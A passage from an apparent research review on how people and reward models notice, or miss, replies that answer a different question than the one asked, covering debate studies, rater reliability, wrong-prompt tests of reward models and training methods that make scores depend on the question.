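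Recall also varied between studies. When the health care speech followed the drug question and participants had no help or instruction to check, recall was 39 percent in Studies 1 and 4, 54 percent in Study 2 and 67 percent in Study 3. Studies 1 and 3 used the same videos, and the difference between their results is probably too large to be due to chance. Recall fell as the average age of the sample rose, from 39 years in Study 3 to 43 in Study 2 and 47 in Studies 1 and 4, but four samples are far too few to show that age is the reason. We therefore can't use these experiments to give a single rate at which people miss dodges, even for one question and one speech.

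### Political interviews

Most of the later experiments come from David Clementson, a researcher in political communication. Fradera (2017), in *Politicians*, describes one in which a reporter interviewed an actor playing a politician with no obvious party. The actor answered every question in some versions of the interview, and in others changed the subject once or gave a terse "no comment". Both kinds of evasion made viewers trust him less, among 200 students and among 200 older Americans.

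This appears to contradict the finding that a dodge does the speaker no harm. The two results are compatible if Clementson's politician moved to a more distant topic, since Rogers and Norton also found that dodging harmed the speaker when the question was about terrorism. Clementson's further analysis suggested that noticing a dodge lowers trust, and that people are less likely to notice a dodge by someone they already trust. A customer who has had good service from the shop's assistant might therefore be slower to question the date for the kettle.

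In *The state of political debates, with Dr. David Clementson*, an interview with Schroeder (2022), Clementson also says that voters in surveys overwhelmingly report that politicians dodge questions, but that the same voters seldom mention a dodge after watching a debate or interview, and are bad at telling whether one occurred. He attributes this to the "truth default", communication researcher Tim Levine's term for people's tendency to believe what they hear until something makes them suspicious.

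An accusation of evasion can make people more suspicious, but not necessarily more accurate. In *Effects of partisan bias on perceptions of evasion*, Clementson and Xie (2020) showed 250 Democrats and Republicans a real interview, with or without the journalist's allegation of evasion. Voters distrusted the politician because they became more suspicious and then saw the politician's words as deceptive. In *When a journalist and politician engage in deception detection*, Clementson and Zhao varied whether the journalist's accusation was true. Voters seemed unable to tell, and went by the politician's demeanor.

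False accusations of evasion are common in real debates too. Clementson examined 14 presidential debates in which candidates accused each other of evasion 54 times. According to Ohio State University, the accused candidate had evaded the question in at most 35 percent of those cases. Candidates gain from accusing their rivals, so the accusations are weak evidence of what they sincerely believed. Still, the high rate of false accusations shows why a count of detected dodges is incomplete without a count of false alarms. An instruction to look for misdirected answers might also lead people to flag more good answers.

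### Asking people directly

*Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998) avoids the problem of memory by having people rate the reply itself. Each of 474 students read a short scenario with one question and one reply, and rated how relevant, responsive and reasonable the reply was. Some replies were open refusals, such as "Come on, let's talk about something else." Others were indirect answers, such as Mary saying she is awfully busy with school when her boyfriend wants her to move in. The rest were evasions, which looked like answers but did not answer the question.

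The students rated evasions as more relevant than refusals but less relevant than indirect answers. Evasions and indirect answers did not differ significantly in reasonableness or responsiveness. So readers who can see the question notice that something is missing from an evasion, but they still rate it more favorably than an honest refusal.

The students also chose a paraphrase of what the speaker had meant: yes, no, or "I am not going to answer you now". For indirect answers they tended to choose "no", as the researchers had intended. For evasions, their choices were close to chance. This suggests that a practical check is to ask a reader what the answer was instead of whether there was one. However, not all of these evasions answered a different question, and the check could miss replies that do. For example, a shop customer who hears "by Friday" could easily name a date, but it would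 be the wrong one.

In all these experiments, the participants were onlookers. The person who asked the question should care more about the answer, though Rogers and Norton point out that taking part in a conversation also takes attention. *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?* (Galantucci and Roberts, 2014) tested people during their own conversations. Pairs of students who did not know each other chatted by text for 15 minutes about a cartoon of five famous people. Four times, for 30 seconds each, the software secretly connected each student to someone who was discussing a different cartoon. Every message still appeared under the label "Partner".

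At the end, the researchers explained that half of the participants had received some messages meant for someone else, and offered $3 for correctly saying which half they were in. In the first experiment, where pairs looked for color differences between their cartoons, 11 of 19 participants said that their conversation had been crossed with another. In the second, where pairs discussed which famous people they would like to spend a day with, 10 of 15 said so. The researchers left out six people who gave contradictory answers. Before the experiments, 20 students and professors had read a description of such a situation, and all of them predicted that the partner would notice.

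The true detection rate may be even lower, because asking people about crossings makes them suspicious. In control sessions without any crossings, 6 of 20 participants wrongly said there had been some, compared with 21 of 34 in the crossed conversations. People could therefore tell the difference to some extent, but not well. They also had four chances to notice, whereas the shop's customer gets one reply.

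The four judges who read the transcripts did much better. They knew what the study was about, had no time limit, and recognized 19 of the 20 crossed transcripts from the first experiment and 16 of the 20 from the second. Most of the conversations therefore contained clear evidence that people missed while taking part. The same contrast appears in Study 1 of the debate experiments, where an instruction to check the answers raised recall from 39 to 69 percent. A stray message from a stranger looks to its recipient like a reply from the usual partner that belongs to another conversation. It is not quite a misdirected answer, though, because the stranger was replying to someone else.

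### People who rate AI responses

Professional raters who compare chatbot replies are more like the transcript judges than the chatting students, because they have the conversation in front of them and their job is to assess the reply. They catch nearly all gross mismatches between question and answer.

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo hired people online to rate responses from several language models. The models had summarized news articles, written product descriptions and answered "how to" questions. To check that raters were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed two responses from one model side by side, one written for the prompt on the screen and the other for a different prompt. Raters gave the misplaced response the lower score more than 97 percent of the time.

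That figure suggests that raters pay attention, but it is weak evidence that they would notice the misdirected reply in the kettle example. A summary of the wrong news article shares almost nothing with the right one, and the raters had the right one beside it for comparison. The reply about Friday comes from the same conversation, concerns the same customer and gives the kind of date the customer wanted. It is more like the drug question example than the War on Terror one, and a rater may have no correct reply to compare it with. If both replies in a pair are misdirected, the rater still has to choose one, and the choice shows only which wrong answer read better.

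The study also looked at which faults raters penalize. One group gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5, while another marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error, including irrelevant material. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. A rater may therefore treat an honest reply such as "I can't see a delivery date for the kettle yet" as a refusal and mark it down heavily, just as the students in 1998 found refusals less relevant than evasions.

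Raters also had difficulty separating one fault from another. They correctly marked the misplaced responses as less relevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form an overall impression that affects their other judgements. If so, a good first impression could also cause raters to miss a relevance error.

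Their second experiment only partly supports that worry. They gave the models hidden instructions to write either confidently or cautiously, and compared the raters' error marks with their own careful annotations. Raters missed more factual errors and more misrepresentations of the request when the response was confident, but confidence did not significantly affect how often they marked a response as irrelevant. However, a rater who believes that "by Friday" is a fact about the kettle has no reason to mark the answer as irrelevant, so the two kinds of error are hard to separate in misdirected answers.

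Later projects also use irrelevant responses to find careless raters. *Community Alignment*, a collection of human preferences between model responses, included attention tests in which only one response suited the prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gives an example in which the prompt asks for an essay for a school science project, and the other responses concern a Mediterranean cruise booking, a recipe and a joke. The project removed more than 350 annotators who failed several quality or performance checks. Attention tests like these catch raters who aren't reading, but a rater can pass them by recognizing only the general subject of a response.

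Unscreened raters can fail to mark down a chatbot that ignores what they say. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022), online workers talked with six chatbots and rated each on seven scales, including one for staying on topic. One of the chatbots ignored the worker entirely. It picked replies at random from other dialogues and replaced some of their words to distort the meaning. Across three rounds with about 250 workers each, between 30 and 44 percent of workers did not rate this chatbot significantly below the others.

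Some workers who failed may have disliked the broken chatbot but not scored it low enough to pass the statistical test, which used only one conversation with it. Haste doesn't seem to explain the failures, because workers who failed spent slightly longer on each conversation than those who passed. The workers had also chatted with the bot themselves, like the students whose conversations Galantucci and Roberts crossed.

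The newest of these studies, *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), had five people label each conversation turn. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns, and the average Cohen's kappa was 0.33. Agreement was highest for two baselines, one of which used random replies. Again, people agreed more about obvious mismatches than about replies that could plausibly belong to the conversation.

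No published experiment seems to have measured how often raters notice that a reply answers a different open question from the same conversation. The 97 percent from Hosking and colleagues probably overstates how often they would notice, and the debate figures probably understate it for raters who can reread the question. *Community Alignment* may already contain some evidence, because its annotators explained 28 percent of their choices in their own words. Where a conversation had several open questions, those explanations could show whether the annotator noticed which one the reply answered.

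## How reward models score an answer to a different question

Like the paid raters described above, reward models nearly always give a response a lower score when it clearly belongs to another prompt. They lower the score less when the other prompt is similar to the right one, as in the shop example, where the refund and the kettle are part of the same conversation. Most available tests keep the answer fixed and change the question, but a developer choosing between two replies to a customer needs to compare different answers to the same question. A reward model can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

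### Responses under the wrong prompt

A wrong-prompt test keeps a response fixed, replaces its prompt with another, and records how the score changes. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran such tests on six publicly released reward models, each with seven to eight billion parameters. They used the validation part of HelpSteer2, which has 519 prompts with two human-rated responses each. Each model scored every response under its own prompt and under four random prompts from the same collection. The mismatch penalty is the average drop in score, measured in standard deviations of the original scores. They also counted how often a response scored higher under its own prompt than under all four wrong ones, which would happen 20 percent of the time by chance.

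In a harder version, a language model wrote three related prompts for each original, all asking for something different from the original. With four prompts in total, a response would score highest under its own prompt 25 percent of the time by chance. Another version, run on 170 to 199 of the prompts, replaced the original with a sub-question. The table gives the penalties and, in brackets, the share of responses that scored highest under their own prompt.

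| Reward model | Random prompts | Related tasks | Sub-question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 3.16 (99%) | 2.16 (97%) | 1.15 (77%) |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 3.60 (98%) | 2.55 (97%) | 1.26 (72%) |
| Tulu 3 | 1.09 (88%) | 1.08 (96%) | 0.70 (77%) |
| ArmoRM | 3.65 (99%) | 1.90 (94%) | 0.97 (73%) |
| URM | 3.25 (99%) | 2.16 (96%) | 1.29 (79%) |
| DPA | 3.37 (94%) | 1.77 (96%) | 0.96 (69%) |

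If the original scores follow a bell curve, a penalty of 1.09 moves a median response to about the 14th percentile, and a penalty of 3 moves it below the 1st. Tulu 3's scores therefore drop much less than the other five models' when the prompt is unrelated, though they usually still drop.

Random prompts of about the same length as the original gave nearly the same penalties, so length alone does not explain them. Rewording the original prompt without changing the task moved scores by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average, so most of the penalty comes from the change in what the prompt asks. Larger models did not always do better. On the older HelpSteer collection, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model had a penalty of 1.99, while the smallest Skywork V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had a penalty of 3.48.

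### Sub-questions and broader questions

The results for sub-questions look much weaker, but they are hard to interpret because *Poolwise* gives no chance level for them. If each response had only one competing sub-question, chance would be 50 percent, and 69 to 79 percent would be a modest result.

A high score under a sub-question can also be correct. Roberts's definition implies that a complete answer to a broad question also answers the narrower questions under it. Suppose the customer asks only when the kettle will arrive, and the assistant gives the date but also explains the refund and the address. A reward model that scores this reply as highly as it would for the broad question "What is happening with my purchases?" is not necessarily wrong. Some of the apparent failures in the table are probably cases like this.

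The researchers also paired each response with a broader question that included the original. For every model, the average penalty was slightly smaller than for the sub-question, at 0.67 to 1.19, but responses scored higher with the original prompt far more often than in the sub-question test, in about 90 to 95 percent of cases. So broader questions lowered scores slightly but consistently, while sub-questions lowered some scores a lot and raised others. This makes sense because a response to the original question is nearly always an incomplete answer to a broader one, while its value as an answer to a sub-question depends on how much unneeded material surrounds the part the user wants.

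Neither comparison matches the shop conversation, where the refund and the kettle are separate issues and a full answer to one question doesn't address the other. The related tasks are probably closer, but they come from separate prompts, and nothing in them makes an answer to the wrong task look like part of the conversation.

Another way to judge these penalties is to compare them with the ordinary difference between two responses to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the share $S$ of the variance in each model's scores that lies between prompts. The remaining variance lies between responses to the same prompt, so the typical (root-mean-square) difference between two such responses, in the same units as the penalties, is

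$$\sqrt{2(1-S)}$$

For the six models, $S$ ranges from 0.34 to 0.64, which gives typical differences of 0.85 to 1.15. The sub-question penalties are about the same size. If misdirection lowered the score of a reply in the shop by no more than that, an ordinary advantage in quality would often offset it.

### Earlier turns and the end marker

In 163 of the HelpSteer2 prompts, the final response follows several turns of conversation. The researchers had 17 reward models score these responses again with only the user's last message as context. Depending on the model, the scores changed by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, several times more than when the researchers reworded a prompt. When they removed only the assistant's earlier replies, the average change ranged from 0.28 to 1.40 standard deviations.

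The earlier turns therefore affect the score, as they must if it is to reflect which question the customer is asking. But these figures are absolute changes, so they don't show whether the scores rose or fell. They also cover single responses, so they don't show whether the history affects which of two candidate replies scores higher. It doesn't if leaving it out shifts both scores by the same amount in the same direction.

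A reward model's input usually ends with a special marker showing that the response is over, and leaving it out can invalidate any of these tests. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the marker, the penalty for random prompts fell from 3.25 to 0.28 for URM, from 3.65 to 0.68 for ArmoRM and from 3.16 to 0.51 for Skywork V2. DPA's input has no such marker, and its penalty did not change. The penalties probably fell because most reward models compute the score from their internal state at the last position in the text, which always held the marker during training. A developer who forgets the marker could wrongly conclude that a reward model ignores the question.

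### When both scores fall and the gap stays the same

A reward model can score both responses in a pair much lower under a wrong prompt and still prefer the same one by about the same amount. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) report this pattern for the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*. They took response pairs from two datasets used to train the model, replaced the prompts with random others from the same dataset, and recalculated the reward gaps. The gaps "still center around their original values."

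This seems to conflict with the large penalties above, but both can be true of the same model. Suppose two responses score 3 and 1 under their own prompt, and −1 and −3 under a wrong one. Each has fallen by 4, which is a heavy penalty. The gap is 2 in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the first response the same 88 percent chance of being preferred. For any two prompts $x$ and $x'$ and any two responses,

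$$\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x',y_1)\big]-\big[r(x,y_2)-r(x',y_2)\big]=\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]-\big[r(x',y_1)-r(x',y_2)\big]$$

The left side is the difference between the two falls, and the right side is the change in the gap. Wrong-prompt tests measure how big the falls are, but the gap changes only if one response's score falls further than the other's.

A simple scoring rule would produce both results: give each response points for general quality and a fixed bonus for being on the same subject as the prompt. Under an unrelated prompt, both responses lose the bonus, so the gap between their scores stays the same. In the shop conversation, a reply about the refund and a reply about the kettle would both get the bonus because both subjects had come up, and the better-written reply would win whatever the customer had just asked.

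Pairwise training allows a reward model to score a response highly even when it answers a different question. Mao and colleagues point out that there are vastly more possible responses than examples in a dataset, so a given pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt. The loss falls whenever the model scores the preferred response further above the rejected one, and the model can often do this from the responses alone, for instance by learning that people prefer confident responses that include a date. The training data rarely show the same two responses under another question with the opposite preference, so nothing corrects a model that would make the same choice there.

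### Prompt-free reward

Mao and colleagues divide a reward model's score into two parts. The prompt-free reward depends only on the response, and the prompt-related reward is the rest of the score, which changes with the question.

Averaging a response's scores over many prompts can give a badly wrong estimate of the prompt-free part. Pairwise training doesn't put scores under different prompts on a common scale, so a few extreme values can dominate the average. The researchers give an example in which one response scores a million under 0.1 percent of prompts and 0 under the rest, while a second scores 0 under those few prompts and 1 under the rest. The first response averages 1,000 and the second averages 0.999, yet the second wins under 99.9 percent of prompts.

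They therefore average probabilities. The prompt-free gap between two responses is the number $d$ that makes the average preference even once it has been subtracted:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\sigma\big(r(x',y_1)-r(x',y_2)-d\big)\Big]=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

The average is taken over prompts, each weighted by how likely it is to go with these two responses. Suppose the reply about the refund outscores the reply about the kettle by 3 when the customer asks about the refund, and by 1 when the customer asks about the kettle. With equal weights, $d$ is 2. Subtracting $d$ leaves +1 under the refund question and −1 under the kettle question, so the question shifts the model's scores in the right direction. But the prompt-free gap of 2 is larger than that shift, so the refund reply scores higher under both questions.

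Mao and colleagues use this quantity to choose training examples, so their remedy belongs with the other training methods below. They acknowledge that a real reward model's scores may not be a simple sum of two parts.

It is less clear how common the problem is. The main evidence for stable gaps comes from one model and from examples in its own training data, where it may have learned particular responses especially well. The gaps also only centre on their original values, so individual wrong prompts could still raise or lower them.

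By contrast, in the six models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested, the score gaps between responses clearly depend on the prompt, at least when the wrong prompt is unrelated. They measured how strongly scores rise with human ratings among responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, Skywork V2's scores rose by 0.40 standard deviations for each standard deviation in the rating, but by only 0.13 under random wrong prompts. This slope fell by more than half for every model except Tulu 3, where it went from 0.30 to 0.23. On the older HelpSteer collection, it became negative for three of the six models, so under a wrong prompt they tended to give higher scores to responses that people had rated lower.

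That is partly reassuring, because the human ratings describe how well each response answers its own prompt and there is little reason for them to predict scores under another one. Some connection should remain, however, because a clear and well-written response has some merit even under the wrong prompt. The results don't show what happens when the new prompt is another question from the same conversation.

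### Removing the question altogether

A reward model may also be able to judge answers without seeing the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on maths problems, using reward models that estimate the probability that a solution is correct rather than models trained on pairwise preferences. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. The researchers repeated the selection with the problem removed from the reward model's input, and again with a different problem in its place. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four maths tests.

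| Reward model and number of solutions | No selection | Correct problem | Problem removed | Different problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, 16 solutions | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, 16 solutions | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B scoring whole solutions, 8 solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B scoring each step, 8 solutions | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

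The reward models kept 71 to 93 percent of the improvement from selection when they scored answers without the problem. When they were given a different problem instead, three of the four lost nearly all of that improvement or did worse than no selection.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models judge whether a solution is coherent more than whether it solves the problem. The results also fit a simpler explanation. A worked solution normally repeats the problem's numbers and the quantity to be found, so a reader can reconstruct most of the problem from it. Removing the problem therefore loses little information, while replacing it with a different problem creates a contradiction with the solution.

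The candidates in this experiment also all attempt the same problem, so the reward model never has to use the problem statement to tell a solution to one question from a solution to another. In the shop, it does have to make that distinction. "Your refund will reach your bank by Friday" is as coherent as "Your kettle will arrive on Thursday", and the model can tell which is the right answer only from the customer's last message. The experiment found that the question adds little when every candidate addresses it. This doesn't show that the question would add little in the shop, but it does suggest that such models can get good results in their usual work without learning to use the question.

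They also found a more encouraging result for one of the Skywork models. Replacing the numbers in each problem with random ones, while keeping the wording, changed the scores more than substituting an entirely different problem did, especially on school maths. So a reward model can be very sensitive to a small change in the question when the change contradicts details in the answer. The kettle reply contradicts the question only weakly, through a clause about banks that doesn't fit a delivery, and many misdirected replies would contain no contradiction at all.

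### Changing the question or changing the reply

The wrong-prompt tests compare one response under two prompts. To choose a reply, a reward model has to compare two responses under one prompt. Suppose it gives these scores to a reply about the refund and a reply about the kettle:

| Customer's last question | Refund reply | Kettle reply |
|---|---|---|
| When will the refund reach my bank? | 4 | 1 |
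| When will the kettle arrive? | 3 | 2 |

Each reply scores higher under its own question, with the refund reply getting 4 rather than 3 and the kettle reply 2 rather than 1. This model would therefore be right about both replies on a wrong-prompt test. But when the customer asks about the kettle, it still prefers the refund reply by 3 to 2. The refund reply leads by 3 on the refund question and by 1 on the kettle question, as in the example of prompt-free reward above, and it wins on the kettle question for the same reason.

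The reverse can also happen, because pairwise training leaves each prompt's scores free to move up or down together. If every score under the refund question were 5 points higher, the scores in that row would be 9 and 6. The model would make the same choices, but the kettle reply would score 6 under the wrong question and 2 under the right one, so the model would fail half of the wrong-prompt test.

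These offsets are large in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that pairing a fixed response with a different wrong prompt changed the score about as much as changing the response did. Across 17 models, responses to the longer half of the HelpSteer2 prompts scored 0.21 to 0.73 standard deviations lower than responses to the shorter half, although human raters found them about equally helpful. Many of the longer prompts were multi-turn conversations, like the one in the shop.

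They also checked whether offsets could explain the mismatch penalties, by replacing the real response with a stock reply: "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." Against random prompts, the original prompt gave the highest score 19 to 21 percent of the time, almost exactly chance. So the penalties for random prompts come from a poor match between prompt and response. Against the related tasks, where chance is 25 percent, the original prompt gave the highest score 43 percent of the time for DPA and 47 percent for the Llama-based Skywork model. For those two models, part of the penalty in the earlier table would have appeared whatever the response said.

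A shop could not flag misdirected replies by low scores alone, because a low score may reflect a long conversation or an unusual question. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cutoff that kept the top 30 percent of responses in half of HelpSteer. For five of the six models, the same cutoff kept 46 to 60 percent of the responses in HelpSteer2. To compare one reply under several open questions, a shop could first subtract the score of a stock reply under each question. This removes the offset but doesn't show whether the model can recognize the right question.

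The Focus section of RewardBench 2, a standard set of tests for reward models, keeps the question fixed and changes the answer. It checks whether a model prefers an on-topic answer to a worse one. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results, URM scored 97 percent, Skywork V2 96 and the Llama-based Skywork model 94. DPA scored 75, ArmoRM 73 and Tulu 3 only 51.

The penalties for random prompts predict Focus scores poorly. ArmoRM had the largest such penalty of the six models but the second-lowest Focus score. The penalties for related tasks predict the scores better, since the three models with penalties below 2 are also the three with Focus scores below 80. Six models are too few to prove a connection, but the pattern suggests that tests with more closely related questions better predict whether a model will choose an on-topic answer.

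A high Focus score would predict good performance on the shop's dialogues only if the benchmark's bad answers were as close to the question as the refund is to the kettle. Topic alone can reveal an answer that drifts off its subject, but not a good answer to another of the customer's questions.

### A crossed design

A crossed test avoids both problems. It scores every combination of several prompts and several responses, where each response is right for exactly one prompt. A model that always favors the same response will be wrong on every prompt but one. Offsets don't affect the result, because the test compares only responses to the same prompt.

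*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) applies a test like this to style. For each task, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model, shown all four, then wrote a prompt to suit each one. In a set about armed robbery, for example, a short, formal response is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop. The test has 1,097 such sets, with three wordings of every prompt.

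The best of the 24 configurations tested picked the right response from four options 49.27 percent of the time. A model that ignored the differences between prompts would reach 25 percent. In comparisons of two responses, where such a model would reach 50 percent, the best result was 69.97 percent. Skywork V2 gave a response its highest score under its own prompt 99 percent of the time when the other prompts were random, but it picked the right response from four options 49.16 percent of the time.

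The design only partly explains that drop. Differences in style are subtler than differences in subject, and people could disagree about which of four explanations best suits a particular reader. A reward model might well do better at telling a delivery date from a refund date. Zhou and Li also used language models to create their prompts and responses, and checked only a fifth of the sets by hand. They found that Skywork V2 ranked the four responses in the same order across all three wordings of a prompt only 58 percent of the time, so a test that words each question only one way could be misleading.

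For a multi-issue dialogue, the test could work as follows:

1. Write a conversation with three open questions, such as those about the refund, the kettle and the address. None of them should be part of another, so that a full answer to one can't also answer the next.
2. Write three endings, in each of which the customer asks one of the questions again. Everything before the ending stays the same.
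3. Write one direct reply to each question. All three should be true, equally polite and about the same length.
4. Score all nine combinations, and count how often the reply to the target question gets the highest score of the three.

A model that recognizes only the general subject of the conversation would be right a third of the time. The test should also vary the order in which the customer first raised the questions, since a model might favor whichever issue came up last. Some replies should name the item they are about, while others should use "it" and include a clue, such as the banks' working days in the original kettle reply. Every reply needs a name or a clue, because otherwise nobody could tell from its wording which question it answered.

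Comparing the scores for any two questions also shows whether the model responds to the target at all. In the table of made-up scores above, the refund reply's lead shrinks from 3 to 1 when the customer asks about the kettle. The difference of 2 measures how much the question changes the lead, and neither a general preference for one reply nor an offset can affect it. But the refund reply still scores higher for the kettle question, which is the wrong result. Anyone running the test therefore needs to report how often the right reply scores higher as well as how much the lead changes.

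Replies of equal quality are also the easy case. In practice, a reward model may have to choose between a polished reply about the refund and a clumsy one about the kettle, such as "Thursday for the kettle, I think it says. Sorry, slow system today." Each direct reply therefore needs a weaker version that gives the same facts in worse prose. Let $t$ be the lead of the good direct reply over the good misdirected one, and $q$ its lead over the weak direct one, all under the kettle question. The weak direct reply then beats the good misdirected reply by

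$$t-q$$

If $t$ is 1.5 and $q$ is 2, the model passes the easy comparison but scores the misdirected reply higher in the hard one. The Bradley-Terry formula gives that reply about a 62 percent chance of being preferred. Testing a range of weaker versions would show how large the difference in quality must be to outweigh answering the wrong question.

People should make the same comparisons, because labellers may prefer a fluent answer over one that addresses the right question, as the debate audiences did. If they do, a reward model that prefers the polished refund reply has learned its training labels accurately, and a developer would have to correct the labels before correcting the model. If people choose the clumsy reply about the kettle and the model doesn't, the problem is in how the model learned from their labels.

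## Training reward models to depend on the question

Researchers have tried at least four ways of making a reward model's scores depend more on the question. They have added responses from other prompts as losing examples, delayed training on pairs that the model can already decide without the question, measured how well a response matches its prompt, and trained on ratings instead of preferences. Nobody seems to have tested any of these on conversations with several open questions. Most of the results come from RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses to the same prompt, so random guessing would score 50 percent.

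### Losing examples from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues introduced the robust reward model (RRM) in 2024. Their method takes a preference dataset, in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response, and creates extra training pairs by moving responses between prompts, which requires no new human labels. When one response was written for the prompt and the other for a different one, the method labels the first as preferred. When both were written for other prompts, it labels the pair a tie. The ties discourage the model from rewarding length or confidence for their own sake, because a long, confident response to the wrong prompt should score no better than a short, hesitant one.

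Two later papers trained RRM as a baseline for their own methods. Mao and colleagues used models based on Llama and Mistral. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent, including each paper's own method, described below.

| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Paper's own method |
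|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 77 | 82 |
| Mistral 7B | 66 | 70 | 75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83.2 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 72.5 | 75.5 | 74.5 |

RRM improved on ordinary training by three to five points. The Gemma figures count every test pair equally, while the others average four categories. Averaged by category, RRM's gain on the smaller Gemma model almost disappears (75.50 to 75.51), because its safety score fell from 83 to 69 percent while reasoning improved greatly. Stock refusals might explain the fall, since "I can't help with that" is a suitable answer to many harmful requests, but RRM labels it the losing answer whenever it comes from another prompt. However, safety rose under RRM in the Llama and Mistral experiments. Lu and colleagues had to adapt the method because the standard Bradley-Terry loss doesn't handle ties.

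Random responses from other prompts are easy to reject, which limits what they can teach. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes the two scores apart with a force of

$$1-\sigma(\text{gap})$$

where the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's. At a gap of 0.5 the force is 0.38, and at a gap of 5 it is 0.007. Once a model has learned to prefer responses on the right subject, a reply about the kettle beats a recipe or a poem by a wide margin, and such pairs have almost no further effect. Models may reach that point without any special training. The six released reward models in the wrong-prompt tests described earlier already caught most random mismatches. This is indirect evidence, since those tests change the prompt and RRM's extra pairs change the response.

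A sibling question from the same conversation gives a harder losing example. The refund reply and the kettle reply both suit the shop conversation, so only the customer's last message shows which should win. The same two replies can also serve twice, with the refund reply winning when the customer asks about the refund and the kettle reply winning when the customer asks about the kettle. Let $d$ be the refund reply's lead averaged over the two questions, and $s$ the amount by which the question shifts that lead in the right direction. The loss on the two pairs together is

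$$-\log\sigma(s+d)-\log\sigma(s-d)$$

For any given $s$, this loss is smallest when $d=0$, meaning the model has no general preference for either reply. In the earlier made-up example, $d$ was 2 and $s$ was 1, so the refund reply won under both questions. The loss there is 1.36, nearly all of it from the kettle pair. Removing the general preference without changing $s$ would lower it to 0.63. If the refund reply instead appears only as the winner under its own question, increasing the general preference for it also lowers the loss.

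A conversation with $n$ separate questions and a correct reply to each yields $n(n-1)$ pairs of this kind, so the shop conversation, with three questions, yields six. The pairs need some care, because a reply that answers two of the questions shouldn't be marked as the worse reply for either. None of the experiments here used sibling questions for training, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

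### Postponing pairs that don't need the question

Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free gap defined earlier to change the order in which the model learns from the existing training pairs, without adding new ones. This gap is the number $d$ that must be subtracted from the reward gap between two responses to make the average preference over plausible prompts equal one half.

The average preference falls steadily as $d$ rises, so a binary search can find the value:

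1. Start with an interval certain to contain $d$. If all scores lie between 0 and 8, the interval runs from −8 to 8.
2. Take the midpoint, subtract it from the reward gap under each sampled prompt, convert the results to probabilities and average them.
3. If the average is above one half, $d$ lies above the midpoint, so keep the upper half of the interval. Otherwise keep the lower half.
4. Repeat until the interval is narrow enough.

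In the shop example, the refund reply leads by 3 under one question and by 1 under the other. The first midpoint, 0, gives an average of 0.84, so the search moves up. The second, 4, gives 0.16, so the search moves down. The third, 2, gives exactly 0.5. The search needs no second reward model, and it can compute the scores under each sampled prompt once and reuse them at every step.

Choosing the prompts is harder. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a prompt $x$ lies behind two independently written responses is proportional to

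$$P(x)\,P(y_1\mid x)\,P(y_2\mid x)$$

The method therefore samples prompts from the dataset and weights each by how likely the language model would have been to write both responses to it. When the researchers have access to the model that wrote the responses, they can calculate this likelihood from its word-by-word probabilities. For other datasets, they roughly approximate it by giving the original prompt a fixed weight $p$ and dividing the remaining weight equally among the other $K-1$ sampled prompts.

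Both versions have a weakness in multi-issue dialogues. A model would almost never answer a request for a poem with a reply about a kettle, so exact weights would put nearly all the weight on the original prompt, and the prompt-free gap would nearly equal the ordinary reward gap. The fixed weights avoid this only by treating unrelated prompts as plausible. A better sample of prompts for the shop would be copies of the same conversation, each ending in a different one of the customer's open questions. The paper doesn't try this, but the rest of the algorithm would work unchanged.

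During training, the algorithm draws pairs from the dataset and calculates the chosen response's prompt-free lead over the rejected one. Pairs whose lead is below a threshold go into the next update, and the rest return to the dataset to be tried again, up to a limited number of times. After each update, the algorithm sorts the recent leads into a low and a high group and moves the threshold partway towards the boundary between them. The threshold has to move because the leads change a great deal as the model learns.

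The rule gives priority to pairs where the model's general preference is weak or contradicts the label. Suppose the model generally favors the refund reply by 2. When the customer asks about the kettle and the kettle reply is chosen, that reply's prompt-free lead is −2, so the model trains on the pair. This would help by either making the model more sensitive to the question or reducing its general preference. In the reverse pair, the refund reply is chosen and has a lead of +2, so the pair goes back into the dataset. The model already ranks that pair correctly, and training on it could strengthen the general preference.

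The method had the highest RewardBench averages in the table, beating ordinary training by ten points for Llama and nine for Mistral. It led by similar amounts when the researchers trained the models on SHP, a collection of preferences from Reddit. Mao and colleagues think it beats RRM because RRM trains on artificial pairs, which can disturb what the model learns from real ones. Their method uses mismatched prompts only for measurement.

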